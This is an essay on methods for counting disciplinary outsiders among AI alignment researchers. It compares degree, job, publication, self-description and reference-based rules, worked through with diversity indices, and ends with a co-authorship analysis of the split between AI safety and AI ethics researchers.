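The degree rule classifies people by their highest or most recent qualification. Degrees are usually public, they don't change when someone updates a website, and most people earned theirs before they started working on alignment. The degree is the obvious measure for someone studying where alignment researchers trained.

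A degree can also go badly out of date. The degree rule will always classify Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, as a physicist, because Kaplan has a Harvard doctorate in physics with a thesis called "Aspects of Holography". The Hertz Foundation, a charity that once funded Kaplan's studies, says in its profile *Jared Kaplan, PhD* that Kaplan first worked in theoretical physics for 15 years. Kaplan then worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and on Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow a written set of principles.

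Sources can disagree about the field of a degree. The Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD* describes Amodei's Princeton doctorate as a PhD in physics, but the list of degrees on the same page has "Biophysics, Physics". Business Roundtable calls it a doctorate in biophysics and computational neuroscience. The thesis was about the collective behaviour of neural circuits, so all of these labels are defensible. The choice doesn't affect the outsider share if the coder puts physics, biophysics and neuroscience all outside the boundary, but it matters a lot when comparing how much physics and biology have contributed to alignment, because it determines which field gets Amodei's credits.

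A person's highest degree is usually also their most recent, but not always. A physicist with a doctorate who later takes a master's in machine learning is an outsider by highest degree and an insider by most recent degree. The rule also ignores unfinished degrees. One of the alumni in the MATS survey was about to join Anthropic and pause a PhD for the foreseeable future. The rule would classify that person by an earlier degree, even if their PhD research got them the job.

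### The tally of Alignment Forum authors

The best-known, or at least most relevant, attempt to apply a degree rule to alignment is the tally of Alignment Forum authors. The two people who made it came from cognitive science and neuroscience and wanted to know how many others in the field had similar backgrounds. They took an existing dataset, counted each researcher's forum posts, sorted the researchers by post count, and added a column for the field of each person's most recent degree.

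Almost everyone on the list had a background in computer science, physics or mathematics. The exceptions were three people with other formal training (Abram Demski, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo) and some researchers who had moved into brain-related topics. The two coders found this uniformity striking but couldn't tell whether alignment needed technical training or whether the field's founders had happened to attract people like themselves.

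The list looks uniform partly because they treated computer science, physics and mathematics as one technical block. The physicists count as outsiders under the broad definition of the home discipline, and the mathematicians do too under the narrow one. The same table could then be used as evidence that outsiders write much of the forum's content.

The coders also doubted their own rule, because they thought most people on the list probably didn't identify much with their formal education and saw themselves mainly as AI safety researchers. They said they had almost certainly got some entries wrong and asked readers for corrections.

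One researcher on the list replied in the comments that their degree was in computer science and AI, but that they had also worked on cognitive science in a Stanford laboratory. One of the coders offered to change the entry to "Computational Cognitive Science".

This response was friendly and sensible, and the new label may well describe the person better. But the old entry was correct under the rule, which asked only for the most recent degree. After the change, one person was coded by work experience and everyone else by degree. The change probably moved that person from insider to outsider. If people with unusual careers are more likely to ask for a correction, accepting such requests will gradually raise the tally's outsider share, even when each change is reasonable.

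The commenter also suggested in the same comment that alignment might be better thought of as a branch of cognitive science than of AI. Someone who believes that has a reason to consider their own time in cognitive science relevant. Another computer scientist with the same history might not have mentioned it.

### Jobs and departments

Classifying people by their current job or department avoids labeling them by degrees in fields they have left. Kaplan counts as an AI researcher because that is Kaplan's current work. This information is often easy to find, since many papers print each author's employer under their name.

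The rule works well when employers have departments named after disciplines, as universities do. The tally of library science articles could separate library scholars from economists this way. AI companies don't usually have a physics department, so the rule codes a physicist or philosopher who joins one to work on alignment as a machine-learning researcher. It therefore finds almost no outsiders on company papers.

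Many people in alignment have no employer to look up. Of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 49% were working or interning on alignment or the related area of AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent was a postdoc on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Coding people by their job would put this respondent in the discipline of their postdoc, which had nothing to do with their alignment work.

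Others have two jobs. The Hertz Foundation lists Kaplan as both an associate professor at Johns Hopkins University and Anthropic's chief science officer. If the professorship is in physics, the coder has to decide whether to use it in coding Kaplan's discipline.

"Current" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the job someone had when they wrote the paper or the job they have when the coder looks them up. The first is usually better, because a later move can't have affected the paper. It is also safer, because biographies go out of date. Stanford HAI still lists Schulman at Anthropic, although Schulman left in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. That mistake wouldn't change Schulman's discipline, but it would change the discipline of someone who had moved from a psychology department to an AI company.

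### Publication records

A coder can also look at what someone published before the paper in question. This method measures what people have actually worked on, its results change as their work changes, and a computer can apply it to a million authors.

*Women in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2026) classifies about 1.7 million European scientists by the references in their articles and conference papers. Each reference was given the discipline of the journal it appeared in, and each scientist was assigned the discipline that came up most often. Kwiek and Szymula call this the "one scientist, one discipline" formula. Scientists needed at least five publications to be included. Kwiek and Szymula think a minimum of ten might have given more accurate results, but it would have excluded many people early in their careers.

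They acknowledge that scientists change disciplines and say they ignored this for simplicity. That may not matter much for measuring the share of women in each discipline, as they did, but it would matter in an alignment tally. Their method classifies people by their whole career, so a physicist who wrote an alignment paper in 2018 and then moved into machine learning could count as a machine-learning specialist on that paper because of later work. A coder should count only work done up to the date of each paper.

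Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, defined a scientist's disciplinary background as the disciplines of the journals they published in during their first active year. This reflects training more closely than a whole-career count does and requires no information about degrees. But it is fragile, because a single journal's label determined the background of the 64% of scientists who published only one paper that year.

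Fontaine and colleagues also gave authors an "AI score", a number from 0 to 1, as Gargiulo and colleagues had done in 2022, but the two studies calculated it differently:

- In the 2022 study, the score is the share of an author's papers that appeared in computer science, mathematics or statistics venues.
- In the 2023 study, it is the share of an author's papers with at least one AI term in the title or abstract.

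For an economist who uses neural networks to forecast prices and publishes only in economics journals, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. For a mathematician whose papers never mention AI, the results would be reversed. The first formula is closer to a discipline rule, because it measures which research community someone publishes in. The second measures topic, so anyone who has written enough about AI will count as an insider, whatever they studied.

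In the 2022 study, the scores had two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1, which suggests that most authors are easy to classify. But the peaks may be partly due to authors with only one paper, who can only score 0 or 1. In their later study, Fontaine and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than three papers because very short careers could produce a misleading score of 1.

### When a physicist becomes a machine-learning researcher

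Any rule that lets people change discipline needs a cut-off. With a publication record, the coder might require machine-learning papers to make up a certain share of the total. If someone has *p* papers in their old field and the required share is *c*, the number of machine-learning papers they need is:

papers needed = *p* × *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

A physicist with 30 physics papers who starts writing five machine-learning papers a year would need six years (30 papers) to reach a machine-learning share of one half, and 14 years (70 papers) to reach 0.7. A younger colleague with three physics papers who started at the same time and wrote at the same pace would reach one half within a year and 0.7 within a year and a half. Even if the two wrote every machine-learning paper together, the 0.7 rule would class the younger one as an insider and the older one as an outsider for over a decade.

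Counting only recent papers avoids this. If the coder looks at the last five years, and both physicists always write five papers a year, machine learning becomes most of their output during the third year after they switch, however long their earlier careers were.

The size of the group depends heavily on the cut-off, as the 2023 study shows. Of the 886,074 authors in Fontaine and colleagues' data who had published in neuroscience, 188,325 had written at least one AI paper, but AI papers made up half or more of the work of only 5,400, and all of the work of only 423. Moving the cut-off from "at least one" to "at least half" makes the group 35 times smaller. The 2022 study used a cut-off of 0.7 to separate two groups of authors with mixed records, but that number apparently came from the distribution of the scores, so there is no particular reason to use it elsewhere.

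Cut-offs in years have the same weakness. If Kaplan has to spend as long in AI as in physics, Kaplan counts as a physicist until the mid-2030s. If we date the move to around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a five-year cut-off makes Kaplan an outsider when the Constitutional AI paper came out in 2022 but an insider now. With a one-year cut-off, Kaplan was already an insider in 2022.

The date a researcher entered a field can also be unclear. Before working at Google as a deep-learning researcher, Amodei was a postdoc at Stanford's medical school. According to the Hertz Foundation, the research there used mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying molecules, to study proteins and look for signs of cancer. Business Roundtable describes the same job as applying machine learning to biomedical data. A coder who relied on the second description would date the start of Amodei's machine-learning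 career to the postdoc, one job earlier than a coder who relied on the first.

People who favour a long cut-off can argue that someone who spent 15 years in theoretical physics probably still thinks like a physicist in some ways, and that this may be just what an outsider brings to alignment. People who favour a short one can reply that everyone who helped build GPT-3 has experience in machine learning.

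No single number of years will satisfy both, because the two sides mean different things by "outsider".

### Self-description

Asking people which discipline they identify with would settle many of these cases. A physicist who has changed fields knows better than any coder whether they still consider themselves a physicist, and a survey can reach people who have no degree, employer or papers.

People describe themselves differently to different audiences. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who is listed third on the 2015 corrigibility paper, what he tells people at parties. He replied that it depends on the venue. He might call himself a decision theorist or a co-founder of MIRI, or talk about his fiction. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, is part of philosophy, economics and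 statistics, so even "decision theorist" doesn't show which side of the boundary he is on.

In a speech at the Vatican in May 2026, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on how neural networks work inside, referred to "computer scientists like myself" (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, published by Anthropic). That would make him an insider under the broad home discipline. But he was telling an audience of clergy that AI was too important to leave to technical people, and he may have meant only that he was a technical person himself.

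Many people asked for their discipline would probably answer "alignment researcher", as the coders of the Alignment Forum tally suspected. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from his publisher Hachette Book Group, similarly describes him as a founding researcher of "AGI alignment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can). This description is fair, but it doesn't help in a tally of who contributes to alignment, because it names the field that the coder is trying to break down. A survey would have to ask people which other discipline they feel closest to.

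Official biographies are a poor substitute for a survey because a coder can't always tell who wrote them. Some are self-descriptions, such as Schulman's, which switches to the first person halfway through. Others come from a press office.

### Divided membership

The coder can count each person partly in each of several disciplines. Subbotin and Aref (2021) did this in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* to find out which disciplines Russia had lost researchers from. They counted the subject labels on each researcher's publications and divided each subject's count by the total.

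Their example is an invented researcher with three publications. The first is labeled mathematics, the second chemistry and energy, and the third mathematics and chemistry. With five labels in total, the researcher is 2/5 mathematician, 2/5 chemist and 1/5 energy scientist. With the broad home discipline, the researcher's outsider value is 3/5.

This method gives more weight to publications with more labels. If we instead count each publication equally and divide its credit among its labels, the researcher is 1/2 mathematician, 1/3 chemist and 1/6 energy scientist, and the outsider value falls to 1/2. This is the same choice as between full and fractional counting of authors, applied to labels.

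Dividing each person's membership between disciplines can change the totals a lot. Suppose ten authors have each done 60% of their work in machine learning and 40% in physics. Assigning each author to their main discipline gives an outsider share of 0%, while dividing membership gives 40%. With the proportions reversed, the figures would be 100% and 60%. Assigning people to a single discipline overstates whichever one is slightly ahead, and the error could be large in a field where many people have changed subject.

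The weakness is that the coder has to choose the proportions. A coder might count Kaplan as half a physicist because that seems fair, about two thirds a physicist based on years worked, or entirely a physicist based on degree. A figure such as 0.68 looks like a measurement even when the coder has made it up. Halves are cruder but less misleading, as long as the coder doesn't also use 0.5 for people whose background is unknown.

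### Three careers under the same rules

The table classifies Amodei, Kaplan and Schulman under four of the rules. It leaves out self-description because a biography is not the same as the person's own answer. The last row splits each person equally between the field of their doctorate and the field of their current work.

| Rule | Amodei | Kaplan | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | Outsider | Outsider | Insider |
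| Current job | Insider | Insider | Insider |
| Publication record | Depends on the cut-off | Outsider at first, then depends on the cut-off | Insider after the doctorate |
| Divided membership | Half outsider | Half outsider | Insider |

If the three wrote a paper together and shared the credit equally, the outsider share would be 67% by degree, 0% by job and 33% by divided membership. These figures are the same whether the home discipline is narrow or broad, provided the coder counts Schulman's doctorate as machine learning.

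Schulman took a less direct path than the table suggests, studying physics at Caltech and then spending a short time in neuroscience at Berkeley before the computer science doctorate. A rule based on the highest degree leaves out both fields. All three people trained in physics at some point, so a coder who counted anyone with earlier training in another discipline as an outsider would classify all three as outsiders.

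That rule would be too generous for most purposes, because a few years of undergraduate physics are not much of a reason to call someone a physicist. But a coder interested in where ideas come from might want to keep some record of that earlier training. Schulman's neuroscience may or may not have influenced later work on reinforcement learning, and a coder can't tell which from a list of degrees.

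### Researchers without a degree

Amodei and Kaplan have no degree in machine learning, so in a sense they taught themselves the subject or learned it at work. If "self-taught" covers everyone like them, it includes most people who changed fields. The term is more useful if it covers only people with no degree in any subject.

Olah, one of them, studied mathematics at the University of Toronto for about a year before dropping out, according to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant to work on his own projects instead of going to university. He later joined Google Brain as an intern and became a research scientist there. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he says he first left university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. By the time of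 the interview he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a famous early paper in the field.

A rule based on degrees can't classify Olah, who has none. If the coder uses his unfinished year of mathematics instead, he is an insider under the broad home discipline and an outsider under the narrow one, which seems a lot to infer from one year. Rules based on job or publications would both classify him as a machine-learning researcher. None of the rules would capture what he told 80,000 Hours, that he thought his early contributions came from combining some knowledge of machine learning with an ability to draw, when hardly anyone else had both.

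Yudkowsky is harder to classify. Horgan writes that Yudkowsky never attended college and calls him an autodidact. He has worked at a non-profit institute he helped found, and much of his influence comes from essays and forum posts. Olah also has no degree, but he has spent years inside the machine-learning profession, while Yudkowsky has worked mostly outside it. A single code for self-taught researchers would hide that difference.

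Of the MATS alumni surveyed, 40% have a bachelor's as their highest degree. The survey report doesn't break these degrees down by subject, but a coder can classify each person by the subject of their degree, as with people who have doctorates. Someone with a bachelor's in computer science is an insider under the broad home discipline, and someone with a bachelor's in philosophy is an outsider until they pass the coder's chosen cut-off.

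There are three ways to code people with no degree. Coding them as insiders makes sense if the home discipline is a set of skills, since people like Olah plainly have them. Coding them as outsiders makes sense if the question is whether alignment depends on people without the usual university training. Giving them their own category avoids choosing between the two, but the group is small and hard to compare with others.

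Suppose a tally gives 60 credits to insiders with degrees, 25 to outsiders with degrees and 15 to self-taught researchers. The outsider share is 25% if the self-taught count as insiders, 40% if they count as outsiders and 29% if the coder drops them. Giving them their own category produces 60% insiders, 25% outsiders and 15% self-taught, from which readers can work out the other figures. That seems the best choice unless the group is too small to make a difference.

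Publication-based rules often exclude these people before the coder can choose a discipline for them. Kwiek and Szymula's rule requires five articles or conference papers in Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications. Gargiulo and colleagues kept only papers from journals and conferences in the Web of Science. Fontaine and colleagues used only peer-reviewed journals to identify work in neuroscience, although they knew that much AI research appears elsewhere. A researcher who had written fifty influential posts on LessWrong and no papers would be missing from all three datasets. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication among the MATS alumni, so a tally of alignment researchers that used such rules could miss many people.

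The missing people are unlikely to be a random sample, because people with a doctorate have usually published papers while earning it, and others have had less reason to publish. To include the missing people, a coder could read the posts and assign a subject to each, but most would be about alignment, the field the coder is trying to divide by discipline.

### How often the rules disagree

Nobody seems to have applied all these rules to one large group of alignment researchers. The closest evidence is from *Comparing Disciplinary Classifications in SSH* (Arhiliuc, Guns and Engels, 2025), which compares three ways of classifying about 152,000 publications by Flemish scholars in the social sciences and humanities. The first uses the authors' departments, and the second uses the journal or book in which the work appeared. The third uses a computer model that classifies each publication based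 on its title, its abstract if it has one, and the name of the journal or book.

The model classified only 58% of publications from humanities departments as humanities, and only 55% of those from social science departments as social science. These areas are so broad that a historian who wrote about philosophy would still count as a match. Many of the mismatched publications were in fields far from their authors' own. For example, authors from economics assessed whether vaccinating elderly people against pneumococcal infection was worth the cost. Their article appeared in a medical journal, and the model classified it as health sciences.

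An economist who writes an alignment paper for a machine-learning conference is in much the same position, because the economist looks like an outsider by department but an insider by publication. In the Flemish data, the department and the journal or book had no discipline in common for 39,555 publications (26%). For those publications, the model's classification matched the journal or book more often than the department, and about a fifth of the time it matched neither.

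That doesn't show that the journal is the better guide, because the model's input included the journal's name, which built in some of the agreement. Arhiliuc and colleagues also point out that the model had been trained mainly on journal articles and sometimes got book chapters wrong. And they were classifying publications, whereas a discipline rule classifies people, and an economist who writes one paper about vaccines is still an economist.

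The rate of disagreement also varied between disciplines. Work from law departments was nearly always about law, but work from sociology departments covered many subjects. Alignment is probably more like sociology, and its researchers have often changed jobs as well as topics, so the rules might give different answers for more than a quarter of them.

Large studies sometimes deal with the difficult cases by removing them. Kwiek and Szymula dropped scientists whose references pointed equally to two disciplines, or to none. When Subbotin and Aref sorted researchers into four broad fields, they compared each person's record with the average and assigned the person to a field only if they stood out clearly enough:

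score = (person's frequency in the field − average frequency) ÷ standard deviation

Subbotin and Aref assigned each researcher to the field with the highest score, provided that score was above 1. They labeled the rest "multidisciplinary", and chose the threshold so that this group would be 10% of researchers. A higher threshold would have made it larger. The method also compares each researcher with everyone else in the data, so adding more biologists could change a researcher's field.

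Setting mixed cases aside would remove many of the people that a tally of outsiders in alignment is about, though it does little harm in a study of migration or of women in science. Gargiulo and colleagues found that researchers who develop AI seldom write papers with those who only apply it in other disciplines. Authors with mixed records provided most of the links between the two groups, so dropping them would make the disciplines look further apart than they are.

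## Measuring the disciplines a paper draws on instead of its authors' training

Someone like Jared Kaplan, who has a doctorate in physics and a job in AI, is hard to classify under any rule for coding people. A coder can avoid this problem by looking at what a paper cites instead of who wrote it. If the dispute is over whether alignment needs ideas from psychology, it may not matter whether a psychologist contributed them or a machine-learning specialist found them in a journal.

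*Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) defends measuring disciplines by references, arguing that they show which knowledge a team actually used, unlike "superficial multidisciplinary labels". Wang and Schneider also treat a paper's references as representing the knowledge it builds on. Reference lists are practical to use because they are public, don't change when an author changes jobs, and are available even when the only name on a paper is a company or a forum username.

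### From a share of references to an index

The simplest measure is the share of a paper's references that fall outside machine learning. *Questioning the impact of AI and interdisciplinarity in science* (2023) used a similar measure for papers that applied AI to COVID-19, the fraction of each paper's references that were about AI. It also calculated the average fraction of the authors' earlier papers that were about AI. Someone studying alignment could likewise score each paper's sources and authors separately.

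A plain share treats all outside disciplines alike, so ten references to statistics count the same as ten to anthropology. Interdisciplinarity measures try to capture more than this. Many of them use three properties that Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, take from earlier work by Stirling:

- Variety is the number of disciplines among the references.
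- Balance is how evenly the references are spread over those disciplines.
- Disparity is how different the disciplines are from one another.

The Rao-Stirling index combines all three:

Rao-Stirling index = sum of (distance × share of one discipline × share of the other), over all ordered pairs of different disciplines

The distance between two disciplines runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Suppose 80% of a paper's references are to machine learning and 20% are to psychology, and the distance between the two disciplines is 0.9. The pair contributes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144. The index includes the pair in both orders, so its value is 2 × 0.144 = 0.288. Counting each pair once would halve the index, so values are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

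If the 20% are to statistics instead, at a distance of 0.2, the index falls to 0.064. That seems reasonable, since machine learning already uses a lot of statistics.

The table compares the index with two simpler measures. The Simpson index is the chance that two references picked at random belong to different disciplines. It equals Rao-Stirling when the distance between every pair of disciplines is 1.

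| References | Share outside machine learning | Simpson | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% machine learning, 20% psychology | 20% | 0.32 | 0.288 |
| 80% machine learning, 20% statistics | 20% | 0.32 | 0.064 |
| 50% machine learning, 50% psychology | 50% | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| 20% machine learning, 80% psychology | 80% | 0.32 | 0.288 |
| 100% psychology | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show why the Rao-Stirling index can't replace the outsider share. The index doesn't treat any discipline as the home discipline, so swapping the shares of machine learning and psychology leaves it unchanged, and a paper that cites only psychology scores zero, just like one that cites only machine learning. It measures how much a paper mixes disciplines, whereas the argument about alignment is usually over how much comes from outside one of them.

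The index also gives little weight to a single important source. If a paper has 50 references and one is to psychology, the index is 0.035, even if the whole method came from that reference. For example, the 1952 statistics paper behind the RLHF formula would barely affect the score of the 2017 paper that borrowed the formula. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) describes a newer measure, by Mutz, that adds variety, balance and disparity instead of multiplying them, which might keep one small component from making the whole score small.

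### How to measure the distance between disciplines

The distances in these examples are invented. Researchers usually calculate real distances from citations, and Wang and Schneider describe two common methods. One treats two disciplines as similar if they cite the same literature, and the other if they cite each other. With either method, the distance is usually 1 minus the similarity.

Machine learning and psychology papers might both cite a lot of statistics papers but seldom cite each other. The two fields would then be fairly close if distance is measured by the literature they both cite, but far apart if it is measured by how often they cite each other.

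When Wang and Schneider used mutual citation to measure distance, nearly all the distances were between 0.95 and 1. The index then becomes almost the same as Simpson's, which ignores distance. In the example above, giving statistics a distance of 0.95 instead of 0.2 would raise the score from 0.064 to 0.304, and borrowing from statistics would score almost the same as borrowing from psychology.

Recent studies still use different measures. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) uses Rao-Stirling with the 252 subfields in OpenAlex and calculates the distances separately for each year. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* uses Shannon entropy, which reflects variety and balance but not distance, because this seemed good enough for a large comparison. Shannon entropy is also easier to reproduce, but it can't distinguish between the first two rows of the table.

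### How well the measures agree

Wang and Schneider tested 16 measures of interdisciplinarity, or 23 counting variants. They applied the measures to 224 Web of Science subject categories, using articles from 2010 and their references. If the measures all captured the same thing, they should have ranked the categories in roughly the same order.

Shannon entropy had a correlation of 1.00 with the Brillouin index, a modified version of it, so there is little reason to calculate both. Its correlation with the Simpson index was 0.86. But measures that used distances mostly had weak correlations with those that didn't.

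The most worrying result is that two versions of Rao-Stirling that differed only in how they calculated similarity had a correlation of just 0.18. A reader who isn't told how the distances were calculated therefore lacks most of what they need to interpret a Rao-Stirling score.

Individual categories' rankings varied a lot between measures. Nanoscience, which people often consider highly interdisciplinary, came 3rd on one measure and 209th on another. It generally ranked low on measures that used distances between disciplines. Those low rankings may be correct, since nanoscientists may cite many disciplines that are close to one another, such as physics, chemistry and materials science.

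Mathematics ranked 221st on one version of Rao-Stirling and 79th on another, although the two versions used the same distances and had a correlation of 0.91. One averaged the scores of individual papers, while the other pooled all the references in the category and calculated a single score.

The choice between averaging papers' scores and pooling their references would matter in alignment. Suppose one paper cites only machine learning and another, with an equally long reference list, cites only psychology. Each scores 0, so the average is 0, but pooling their references gives an even mix and a score of 0.45. The pooled score shows that the field as a whole draws on both disciplines, while the average shows that no paper combines them.

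Wang and Schneider doubt that diversity is enough to establish interdisciplinarity, because a paper can cite two disciplines without connecting them. They recommend no longer using the current measures in policy studies. Their test compared whole subject categories, so it doesn't show how much the measures would differ on individual papers, and it can't show which measure is best because nobody knows the true ranking. But the test is still a strong reason not to rely on a single index when describing alignment research.

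### Whether mixed teams cite mixed sources

If teams from several disciplines reliably cited several disciplines, it wouldn't matter much whether a coder looked at authors or references. Abramo and colleagues tested this in Italy, where every professor must belong to exactly one of 370 official fields, so most of the work of coding people was already done.

They took 43,667 publications from 2006–2016 whose authors were all professors at Italian universities. They classified each reference by the Web of Science category of its journal, then measured the diversity of the references with a transformed version of the Rao-Stirling index:

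integrated diversity = 1 ÷ (1 − Rao-Stirling index)

The lowest possible value is 1, for a paper whose references all fall in one category. The paper with 80% machine-learning and 20% psychology references would score 1.40.

| Authors | Publications | Average diversity of references | Citing only one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author | 19,286 | 2.95 | 13.7% |
| Several authors, one field | 16,624 | 3.32 | 7.1% |
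| Several authors, several fields | 7,757 | 3.86 | 4.9% |

Mixed teams did cite more widely. Part of the difference comes from team size, since larger teams cited more widely even when all their authors came from the same field. But the pattern remains among papers with three authors. The average was 3.36 when all three came from one field, 3.76 when they came from two, and 4.30 when each came from a different one. References were also more diverse when the authors' fields belonged to different broad areas, such as physics and medicine.

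For a single paper, though, the authors' fields are a poor guide to the references. The averages for lone authors and mixed teams differ by about 0.9, but the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2.0, so the groups overlap a lot. The three papers with the most diverse references in the dataset each had one author. The top paper, by the physicist Valerio Lucarini, was about geometric patterns and cited work in 31 categories. Of the papers by mixed teams, 4.9% cited work in only one category.

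An author's field can matter more than whether the team is mixed. Biologists writing alone averaged 4.44, compared with 3.74 for teams from two fields and 2.37 for lone authors in mathematics and computer science. If the same is true in alignment, a biologist's paper might look more interdisciplinary than a machine-learning specialist's just because biologists usually cite more widely.

The dataset left out any paper with a co-author from abroad or from outside a university, so it probably under-represents big collaborations. The same rule would have excluded nearly all alignment research done at companies. The official fields are also imperfect, because a statistician can spend years on medical research and still be listed as a statistician.

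### Why authors and references can disagree in alignment

Suppose a physicist moves into alignment and writes a paper that cites only machine-learning work. Under a degree rule, the paper's outsider share is 100%, but its Rao-Stirling index is 0. If a team of machine-learning specialists writes a paper with 20% of its references to psychology, the outsider share is 0% and the index is 0.288.

Newcomers have to show reviewers that they know the existing literature, which is mostly machine learning. They may still be using what they learned in physics, such as a habit of looking for simple mathematical laws. But people rarely cite anything for skills they picked up as students, so the reference list would miss this contribution.

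Using a discipline's ideas without involving people trained in it is also common enough for people to study. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines which psychology research is cited in papers on large language models, and *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers have used psychological theories at different stages of building these models. Counting authors' disciplines would miss much of this work if few psychologists took part. But counting references doesn't show whether researchers understood the theories they cited, and the subtitle of *The Incomplete Bridge* refers to AI research "(mis)engaging" with psychology.

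The two kinds of measure can also move in opposite directions over time. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its index of how widely these papers cite other fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, partly because researchers increasingly cited other language-processing papers.

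Something similar could happen in alignment. Wang and Schneider quote Leydesdorff and Rafols's suggestion that a new specialty draws heavily on its parent disciplines at first, then cites itself more as it matures. An alignment researcher who uses the RLHF formula today can cite the 2017 paper instead of the 1952 one, so the reference for the same idea now goes to machine learning. A falling index would therefore not prove that alignment had stopped using outside ideas or that fewer outsiders were joining.

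### References without labels

Most of these measures require assigning a discipline to every reference. Abramo and colleagues assigned disciplines by journal, which works badly for alignment research because so much of it appears in preprints and forum posts. OpenAlex assigns topics to individual works, so it can label some preprints, but a LessWrong post may not be in its database.

Researchers usually deal with incomplete reference data by setting a minimum for how many references must be labeled. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) calculates a paper's diversity only if at least ten of its references, and at least half the list, have a subfield label. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) samples each paper's references and requires labels for at least five references and 70% of the sample. It also found that the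 completeness of reference data varied a lot, especially in the arts and humanities, so references to philosophy may be among those most likely to be missing.

These minimums still leave a lot of room for error. Suppose an alignment paper has 50 references. Twenty are to machine-learning papers, five are to psychology journals, and the other 25 are to unlabelled preprints and forum posts. Half the references have labels, so the paper would pass the 50% test. The labelled references are 80% machine learning and 20% psychology, which again gives 0.288. If all the unlabelled ones are about machine learning, the true figure is 0.162. If 20 of them are about psychology and five about machine learning, it is 0.450.

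The lower figure seems more likely here, because psychologists mostly publish in journals, which have discipline labels, while alignment researchers often publish elsewhere. Ignoring the unlabelled references would make alignment papers look more interdisciplinary than they are. A coder could label those references by hand, but would have to decide what discipline a forum post about alignment belongs to.

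Even when a discipline label exists, it can be ambiguous. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) lists subjects that researchers have applied to giving AI systems human values, and notes that several of them, including cognitive science and robotics, are interdisciplinary. A reference to cognitive science could count as psychology, as computer science, or as a discipline of its own, and each choice gives a different score.

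### Borrowed ideas without references

Authors don't always cite the discipline an idea came from, particularly once the idea is too familiar to seem borrowed. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that this has happened with economics. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 87% used utility maximization, the idea that a rational agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score. In 82%, people's preferences stood in for their values. Smart and colleagues trace both ideas largely to economics and call the commitment to them "often unstated".

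The 87% is not surprising, because the sample came from a search for work citing four well-known papers, including the 2017 RLHF paper and the InstructGPT paper. RLHF trains a model to maximise a score, so nearly any paper that builds on it will get a yes for utility maximization. Pairs of readers agreed on this question 84% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most answers were yes. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect).

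It is also debatable whether maximising a reward still counts as economics after decades of use in computer science. Smart and colleagues did not count how many of the papers cited economists, so we can't tell from their figures how often such references are missing. But if they are right about where the ideas came from, a measure based on references will understate the influence of economics on alignment.

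References can also overstate how much a paper draws on another discipline. An author may cite a philosopher in the opening paragraph and never use the philosopher's work. Abramo and colleagues acknowledge that citing another discipline doesn't always mean using its knowledge.

### Links between safety and ethics researchers

A different way to look for crossing is to study who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, does this for its 6,442 conference papers. They scored each paper by its keywords:

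safety score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A score of 1 meant a paper was pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant a mix. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, keeping only the 4,564 with at least two papers in the collection.

If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen each other at random, about 50% of the links would have stayed within one camp instead of 83.1%, so the separation looks real. Its size is harder to judge, because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted those authors' links. If they excluded those links, the 83.1% describes only links among the other 49% of authors.

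Their best-known result, as stated in the abstract, is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The detailed results, however, are about authors rather than papers. The 5% of authors with the most links lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with the divide between the two communities. A few very well-connected people hold the whole network together, and they would link almost any two groups within it.

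Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. This result is quoted less often, but it is better evidence of separation between the two groups.

The labels describe what people write about and not what they studied, so they don't measure disciplines as a disciplinary tally would. If an economist and a machine-learning specialist write two papers together on fairness, their link stays inside the ethics camp even though they come from different disciplines. Two collaborators who both have machine-learning doctorates may be linked across camps if one works on fairness and the other on deceptive models.

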